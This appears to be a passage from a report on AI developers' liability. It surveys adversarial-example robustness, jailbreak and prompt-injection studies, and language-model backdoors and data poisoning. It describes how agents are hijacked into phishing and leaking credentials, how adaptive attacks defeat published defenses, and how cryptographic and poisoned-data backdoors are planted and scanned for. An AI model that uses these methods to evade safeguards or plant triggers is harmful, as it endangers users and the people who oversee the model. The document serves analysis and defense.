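A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples, but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the dimension of the inputs. The proof relies on the fact that any one smooth function, chosen in advance, is extremely unlikely to fit n noisy labels. If the function's Lipschitz constant is L, the probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

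The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits the data more closely than the noise should allow. It also assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weights for a common family of two-layer networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is necessary for networks with three layers. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that a weaker condition on the inputs is enough if the model is not too large relative to the number of examples.

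Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a robust model for a real dataset, ImageNet, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate "highly speculative". The robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Language models with 10 to 100 billion parameters are now common, so if the estimate is right, the obstacle is again expense.

But the law gives a minimum number of parameters, which may not be enough. Peter cites work on one kind of model that stays fragile no matter how many parameters it has. The law also concerns a model's fit to its training data, whereas users care about how it handles new pictures. And a developer can avoid the law's requirement by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise, an approach that Bubeck and Sellke say has worked in experiments.

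The four results suggest that robustness needs more data, larger models and some loss of accuracy, but they don't establish how much of each. None of them shows that adversarial training is futile.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well developers' models resist adversarial examples. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and gives the model credit for a picture only if it classifies the picture correctly under all four.

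| Model | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The first row predates AutoAttack and uses a weaker test, so the table probably understates the progress. The last two rows come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. Everything in the table is at least two years old but still nearly current, since Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, but the two models are less than 2 points apart.

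Some research continues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that makes several networks more robust, again with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. But no recent improvement is close in size to the jump between 2017 and 2024.

The leading models do worse on harder tasks. The best ImageNet model that Bunzel lists gets 78.80 percent of ordinary pictures right and 62.12 percent of altered ones, with alterations limited to 4/255 instead of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures are 75.13 and 44.78 percent.

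Bunzel's main point is that papers on robustness rarely mention how accurate the model would have been without it. On average, the models on RobustBench were less accurate on ordinary images than standard models of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. MeanSparse is 5.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best standard model of any design, which reaches 99.5 percent.

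### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small problem remained unsolved. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different numbers of artificial pictures, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, amount of data and picture quality. The formulas indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training data, and a network with less than a third of the parameters did beat it by about 1 point with the same computing power. More data helped a great deal, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory would suggest. The best model trained on 300 million different artificial pictures, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real ones for training.

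The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 percent, however large the model and the data set. Getting near that limit would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record model took a little over 10²¹ calculations, around a billionth as many.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 altered pictures that their best model got wrong. On average, they recognized about 64 percent. Assuming they would have recognized all the pictures the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

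The explanation seems to be that some alterations change what the picture shows, as in one example where a horse no longer looks like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid for this reason. Without those, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the people's to 96.46 percent. The people tested were three colleagues, a very small sample, and they had a stake in the result. The attack also targeted the model, so the human figure measures how well people cope with pictures designed to fool a machine and is weak evidence of how easy it would be to fool people. But if the finding is even roughly right, a perfect score on this test is impossible, and it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for not reaching one.

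An ordinarily trained classifier gets almost all of every 100 altered pictures wrong, while one trained with the best known methods could get about 75 right. People would get about 90 right, so a better classifier should perhaps avoid another 15 errors, but nobody knows a practical way to prevent them. The last 10 may not be the classifier's fault, since people would get about that many wrong too. The argument that the flaw is inherent in the training method is strong for these last 25 errors and weak for the roughly 75 that known methods could prevent.

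### A reasonable alternative design

A plaintiff could therefore propose adversarial training as a reasonable alternative design. The NCSC's scoring method gives a rough idea of how demanding this would be. The NCSC has not scored adversarial training, so these scores are this report's own:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | With the usual ten-step search, each training step costs nine times as much, and the finished model makes more ordinary errors |
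| Knowledge | 2 | Specialists have known the method since 2017 and there are public tools, but many developers have never used it |
| Feasibility | 2 | It works well against small alterations, less well on harder tasks, and requires retraining |
| Total | 7 | Hard |

Cost could arguably score a 2. Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion implies that 10²¹ calculations would occupy a single chip for about four weeks, which almost any company could afford, although larger pictures would need far more. Even then, the total is 6, which is medium. Adversarial training seems unlikely to count as easy, so leaving it out is not "unforgivable" in the NCSC's sense. Musser and Dempsey ask what a reasonable developer would do, which is a less strict test because a remedy can be hard and still be worth its cost.

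The loss of ordinary accuracy is probably the larger drawback, since it affects users every day. Suppose a company replaces the best standard classifier with MeanSparse, and 1 percent of a million inputs are attacks. If the standard model fails under every attack, MeanSparse prevents about 7,500 successful attacks and causes about 58,000 additional ordinary errors. By Judge Hand's reasoning, the change is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least about eight times as much harm as an ordinary error. For a system that screens uploads for illegal images, a successful attack might well be that harmful.

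These figures may overstate how well the defense works, because attackers can exceed the limit or try one picture after another until one works. They may also exaggerate the danger, since AutoAttack assumes that the attacker has the weights.

A developer who trains a classifier in the ordinary way has little defense on the other parts of the test for avoidability. The flaw has been well known for a decade, public tools reveal it almost at once, and the developer chooses the training method. Whether the flaw counts as avoidable therefore depends almost entirely on whether the benefits of safer training outweighed its drawbacks for that product.

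The date of sale also affects whether a plaintiff can prove that the alternative would probably have prevented the injury. If a standard model fails under every attack, the 2017 version of adversarial training would have prevented about 46 percent of the failures, which is not quite "more likely than not". MeanSparse would have prevented about 75 percent. So the same claim about the same kind of classifier could fail for a product sold in 2018 and succeed for one sold in 2026.

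An expert could try to settle the matter by running the altered picture through an adversarially trained model, as with the hospital scan, but the result would be misleading because an attacker facing that model would have designed a different picture. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 86 percent of images correctly when the attack targeted an ordinarily trained copy, but only 45.8 percent when it targeted the network itself. The court would therefore need to know how the safer alternative performs against attacks aimed at it.

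## Manipulated language models: how much do developers' choices matter?

Safer and weaker designs are easier to compare in language models, because many companies offer similar models at the same time and outsiders can attack them all. If one model resists manipulation far better than another of the same age, the developer of the weaker one could probably have made it safer.

### DeepSeek and its US rivals

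In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

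CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In the simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details.

A plaintiff could apply the formula from the hospital-scan example. If a US model withstands every attack that R1-0528 withstands, using it instead would have prevented (94 − 8) / 94 ≈ 91 percent of the harmful answers and 11/12 ≈ 92 percent of the hijackings. Both figures are far above the "more likely than not" threshold.

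NIST was not neutral, as its news release quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That may have influenced the choice of tests, but it probably doesn't explain a gap this wide. A bigger problem is that the models may not have been tested under the same conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. CAISI could only have done this with models whose weights are public, which excludes GPT-5 and Opus 4. Any filters in OpenAI's and Anthropic's services would have improved those models' scores.

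The weights of gpt-oss are public, so it is the fairest comparison. TechRepublic reports that the US models complied with 5 to 12 percent of the requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, a model with public weights refused at least 88 percent of the requests, and training probably explains most of the gap.

### Time and money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. On the second, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new one. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so developers have so far only made attacks harder.

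AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists manipulation. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them, a judgment based on experience with many developers rather than on an experiment. This judgment bears directly on the fourth part of the test for avoidability, whether a flaw traces to a choice.

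The same model can also resist jailbreaks well on one subject and poorly on another. Xander Davies of AISI, in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), puts the time for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The developer evidently knew how to build a stronger defense and used it selectively. It may have had a good reason, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests on a subject with few innocent uses.

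In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to estimate what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking (FAR.AI, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and a jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,000.

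According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. Anyone could find the ingredients of some of the jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of web searching, which is close to Christey's "found in five". FAR.AI has compiled the defenses into a minimum standard for leading models. This resembles Dempsey's floor, although a list of attacks would need updating much more often than a ban on default passwords.

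The prices apply to an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A criminal group or a government could easily afford $14,000, so even the best result does not guarantee protection against a serious attacker.

### The same attackers against every model

Public competitions, in which people design attacks for each model, provide another comparison. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded more often than attacks typed directly to the model. For breaches of confidentiality, the success rates were 29.8 percent for hidden attacks and 7.8 percent for direct ones.

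Zou and colleagues then tried a selection of the attacks on each model. One query produced violations for 20 to 60 percent of the targeted behaviors, and ten queries raised that to nearly 100 percent for most models, including some that had not been in the competition.

A follow-up study of prompt injection, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), analyzed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. A participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and kept it from the user. Every model failed at least sometimes, but the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37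 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Capability again explained little of the difference in how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe matter more. Each participant in the competition saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation could not attract or deter attackers. However, participants were free to choose their targets, and the paper's contributors included employees of several companies whose models were tested, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

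After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested all the models against 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in it. These worked 53 percent of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 during the competition succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

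This asymmetry helps separate avoidable flaws from ones that come with the method. An attack that works on the most resistant model and most others probably exploits something common to how language models learn to follow instructions. If an attack works only on less resistant models, some other developer has already found a way to stop it.

Results for Google's models suggest that a developer can catch up. The rerun attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model had an advantage, though, because nobody in the competition had designed attacks for it. To keep the attacks current, the organizers have held new rounds of the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

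### Training and filters

Figures for whole products do not show how much of the resistance comes from the weights. Anthropic offers one model under two names, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while only approved organizations can use Claude Mythos. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 may therefore owe as much to the safeguards as to the weights.

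In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, that separated the model's own resistance to attack from the effect of additional safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without the safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. So out of 100 persistent attacks, the model withstood about 21 on its own, the safeguards stopped about as many more, and about 57 succeeded.

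The safeguards prevented about 27 percent of the eventual breaches ((78.6 − 57.1) / 78.6). A developer that left them out could argue that they probably would not have saved a particular victim of a persistent attacker. A court following Judge Hand's reasoning could still require them, because preventing a quarter of the breaches may be worth far more than the safeguards cost.

OpenAI reported lower failure rates in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which are placed in outside material, so 2.87 percent of the indirect injections succeeded. These results don't establish that GPT-6 Sol is six times as safe as Anthropic's model from February, because each company chose its own attacks and tasks. A court would learn more from tests in which the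 same attackers try every product.

### Twelve broken defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that language models share a limit. The researchers tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one adaptively, adjusting the attack to the defense and repeatedly improving it. Some attacks were automated, and others came from a competition with more than 500 participants.

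| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious input | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious input | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

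MetaSecAlign had let through only 2 percent of attacks on a standard test, and Spotlighting as little as 1 percent. David C recommends marking outside material, and Spotlighting is one way to do it. It may still have some value against careless attackers, but these results support David C's warning about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

The results are better evidence of whether a defense can fail than of how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't see. They also tested each defense in isolation, whereas a company can combine several and watch for repeated attempts. However, they found that stacking filters still left both the filters and the model open to attack.

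The findings of Nasr and colleagues count most against developers who rely on a fixed list of old attacks. A model that fails 2 percent of the time on such a test may fail 96 percent of the time against an attacker who adapts. Since October 2025, it has been hard to call such a test a reasonable check before release. Training on a fixed list has the same weakness. In image classifiers, only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has produced lasting robustness, and Nasr and colleagues expect the same to be true of language models. The search is much harder with language, because attackers can change words in countless ways and current automated methods are slow.

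### The first few words of a reply

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined one training choice closely in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared models before and after safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token:

D = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two versions give to token t, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two versions give every token the same probability. D was large for the first few tokens of the answer and small after that.

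Safety training had therefore mainly changed how the models began their replies. A reply that starts with "I cannot" nearly always continues as a refusal, and this was largely true even of models without safety training when the researchers supplied those opening words. Training can thus achieve a low loss by changing only the opening. But if a reply begins without a refusal, little in the weights makes the model refuse later.

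To change this, Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. For a harmful answer h to a request x, with r as the refusal, the additional training minimizes

−log p( r | x, first k tokens of h )

with k varying from example to example. The model learns to recover from a bad start of any length within the range, and ordinary examples in the same training help it stay useful. They tried this on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When a test started the reply five tokens into a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully about 42 percent of the time and the retrained one about 3 percent. Against a well-known automated attack, the success rate on one set of requests fell from about 66 to 19 percent. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

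This is good evidence that a feasible measure exists, at least for a small model from 2023. The retrained model still had a sizable failure rate against the automated attack, and nobody in that test designed a new attack for it. Circuit Breakers, published at about the same time, is also meant to interrupt harmful content at any point in a reply, by changing the model's internal activity. Nasr and colleagues later defeated it every time.

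Developers have since added other measures that do not depend on the opening words. OpenAI trains models to reason about its safety rules before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers can stop an answer partway. UK AISI links the progress on biological misuse to both measures and to faster repair of newly discovered jailbreaks. Reasoning may also help a little against prompt injection. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks worked 30 percent of the time on a version of Kimi K2 that reasons first and 35 percent of the time on one that doesn't.

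Shallow safety training is now a known weakness with at least a partial remedy. By Christey's reasoning, training only the first few words of a refusal is less forgivable today than it was in 2023.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so an attacker succeeds at least once with probability

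1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The first and third rows use the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. At those rates, if someone sends one malicious email to each of 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 850 attacks succeed on the weaker model and 50 on the stronger one. But if an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts on a single victim, at least one almost certainly succeeds against either model. How much a safer model helps therefore depends heavily on the kind of attacker, and so does the P in Judge Hand's formula.

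Attempts are rarely independent, though. In Anthropic's test, the success rate for a single attempt was 17.8 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be practically certain to succeed within 200 attempts, but only 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by then. One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. If each attempt succeeds 22 percent of the time in four fifths of cases and never in the rest, the average is 17.6 percent, but no number of attempts will raise the share of cases with a successful attack above 80 percent.

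Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that favor the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, and a method that works once may work again on other users. In the 2026 competition, one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes still grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the models did not become harder to break as the competition went on.

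A developer can cut short a series of jailbreak attempts by closing the attacker's account. This is less useful against prompt injection, because an attacker who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need an account with the developer.

Whether a success rate is acceptable therefore depends on the number of attempts and the harm one successful attack would do. To keep the chance of a breach in 1,000 independent attempts below 10 percent, a developer needs a rate of about 0.01 percent per attempt. OpenAI reports that rate for direct injection, but its rate for indirect injection is nearly 300 times as high. Checking a rate of 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 tests without a breach. If one breach would be ruinous, limiting what the agent can do makes more sense than waiting for a lower rate.

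### Scoring resistance training

The NCSC has not scored the training of language models to resist manipulation, so these scores are again this report's own. Cost gets a 2. A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford another round of training, but it also has to pay people to keep finding new attacks, and some users will get unnecessary refusals. Knowledge gets a 2 because the general methods are public but the best developers keep the exact details private. Feasibility also gets a 2 because training makes failures much rarer but has never eliminated them. The total is 6, which is medium.

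A small developer could argue for a 3 on knowledge, which would make the total 7, rated "hard". Either way, a lack of resistance training is not "unforgivable" by the NCSC's method. A court asking about reasonable care could still blame a developer for a model that complies with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The problem was well known, a routine test would have revealed it, and other developers of the period had done much better. The case against the developer of Opus 4.5 over the remaining 0.5 percent would be far weaker, because no rival in the competition did better.

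Resistance training does little to stop people from misusing open-weight models they run themselves, because they can easily remove the trained refusals, as UK AISI notes. It is much more useful against prompt injection, where the person running the model is usually the victim and has no reason to remove the protection.

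## Backdoors: could a developer find one before release?

A developer can attack a model to estimate how well it resists jailbreaks and prompt injection. This works badly for finding a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase that nobody would type by accident, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase sees a normal model.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

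Most known backdoors come from data poisoning. The attacker plants training examples that pair the trigger with the desired behavior, while the rest of the data is ordinary. Training lowers the loss on both kinds of example, so the model learns the attacker's rule alongside its normal task. A malicious supplier that trains a model for someone else can also edit the weights directly or build the backdoor into the network's architecture (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

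*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back, and the model does well. But the firm has added a backdoor that lets it sell approvals. The model will approve any application if someone uses a secret method to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

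The bank's test measures average accuracy, and inputs that trigger the backdoor are too rare to affect the average. If one application in a billion happens to contain the trigger, a test on 100,000 applications has a 0.01 percent chance of including one. A model that rarely fails on ordinary inputs can therefore still fail every time someone who knows the trigger includes it in an application.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

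Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a skilled supplier can hide a backdoor from every practical test if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. They proved two versions of this result, which differ in what the tester can examine.

In the black-box version, the tester can send the model any inputs but cannot look inside it. This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it gives its usual answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who has seen other people's backdoored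 inputs still can't make a new one.

In the white-box version, the tester also gets the weights and the training data. The guarantee is that for every efficient test T,

| Pr[ T accepts a backdoored model ] − Pr[ T accepts a clean model ] | ≤ a negligible amount

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model, and a difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. No efficient test does meaningfully better than random guessing.

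Goldwasser and colleagues proved that two simple kinds of learning allow backdoors that no efficient test could find, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as believed. One, called random Fourier features, compares each input with many randomly chosen wave patterns. The other uses a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases the supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that the supplier can exploit. For random Fourier features, telling these numbers from truly random ones would be at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions. For the network, the proof assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, which means finding a small group of points, all linked to one another, hidden in a large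 random graph.

Nobody has proved that the lattice and clique problems behind these backdoors are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which refuted the widely believed Exponential Time Hypothesis. This does not by itself break the backdoors, because they only require that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the lattice and clique problems. A running time of 2^√n is less than exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is still 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps. Google DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit RSA, announced in November, would matter only to a supplier that used this old system for its signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version based on lattice problems. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would damage the theorem much more.

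The theorem has little relevance to most backdoors a developer is likely to encounter. It concerns a malicious supplier with expert knowledge of cryptography, and the white-box proof does not cover the large networks behind chatbots. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors from poisoned data would usually be detectable, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary tests would miss a crude backdoor or an accidental flaw.

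Even against a skilled supplier, a customer can choose the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and a proof doesn't help a customer that hired the supplier for its expertise and has no agreed algorithm to check. Training the model a little further may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make the signature-based backdoor survive it. If a developer buys a model with this kind of backdoor, a court could reasonably examine the developer's choice of supplier but could hardly fault its testing.

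### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Somebody might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

Their starting point is an old trick for repairing unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with n hours, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out:

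(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

Each of the three questions has a 15 percent chance of being a bad input, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. Because this is less than half, the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the majority answer, which is almost certainly right after enough repetitions. The user never learns which inputs were bad. The same method protects against a backdoor that affects only a few chosen inputs, because the model never receives the attacker's input directly.

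Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the classifier across the full range of ordinary inputs. Randomized smoothing, the certified defense against adversarial examples, looks similar but is a poor defense against backdoors, because it queries the classifier at points close to the input, and a malicious supplier can corrupt the outputs at all of those points.

But the method works only if the answers to the questions combine into the right answer, as the additions do. The researchers proved that this is possible when the correct labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple rules such as a shallow decision tree, and they describe their results as preliminary. Nobody knows such a rule for recognizing faces or answering questions, so a developer of a language model could not use the method today.

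### Two hundred and fifty documents

A developer that trains its own model on text from the web doesn't have to trust a supplier, but strangers wrote the text. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it. One earlier experiment used 0.1 percent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below, and an attacker would need more for a larger model.

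Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, into each training set. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

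The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test whether it worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

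The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

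So a developer can't count on a huge dataset to dilute the effect of poisoned documents. Reading samples won't help much either. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 random documents from the largest training set would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter might well catch long stretches of gibberish, but an attacker could choose a behavior whose examples look like ordinary text.

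The experiment has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple and not very harmful behavior, and more complicated behavior might require more documents. The largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a related test, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. But Anthropic showed in 2024 that some behavior planted in finished models survived safety training.

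### Scanning a finished model

If a developer can't keep all the poison out, it can still examine the model before release. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. The scanner takes advantage of a tendency of backdoored models to store their poisoned examples especially well:

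1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. These often include pieces of the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, makes the output less random, and changes what the model writes.
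4. It ranks the fragments by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate a language model's backdoor, whereas a software backdoor usually requires the exact password. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88 percent) with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most cases when tested on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies.

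Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 20 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would produce many false alarms if backdoors are rare. If 100 of 100,000 public models had one, the scanner would flag 88 of them, along with 999 clean models. A developer can check a suspected trigger by adding it to some prompts and looking at the answers, which makes false alarms less of a problem.

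Missed backdoors are the greater worry. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says it tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. It says the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. A trigger can also be a theme instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with a fictional world, such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise with one setting and short outputs, so the complete scanner might do better. But there may be no recurring phrase for it to find.

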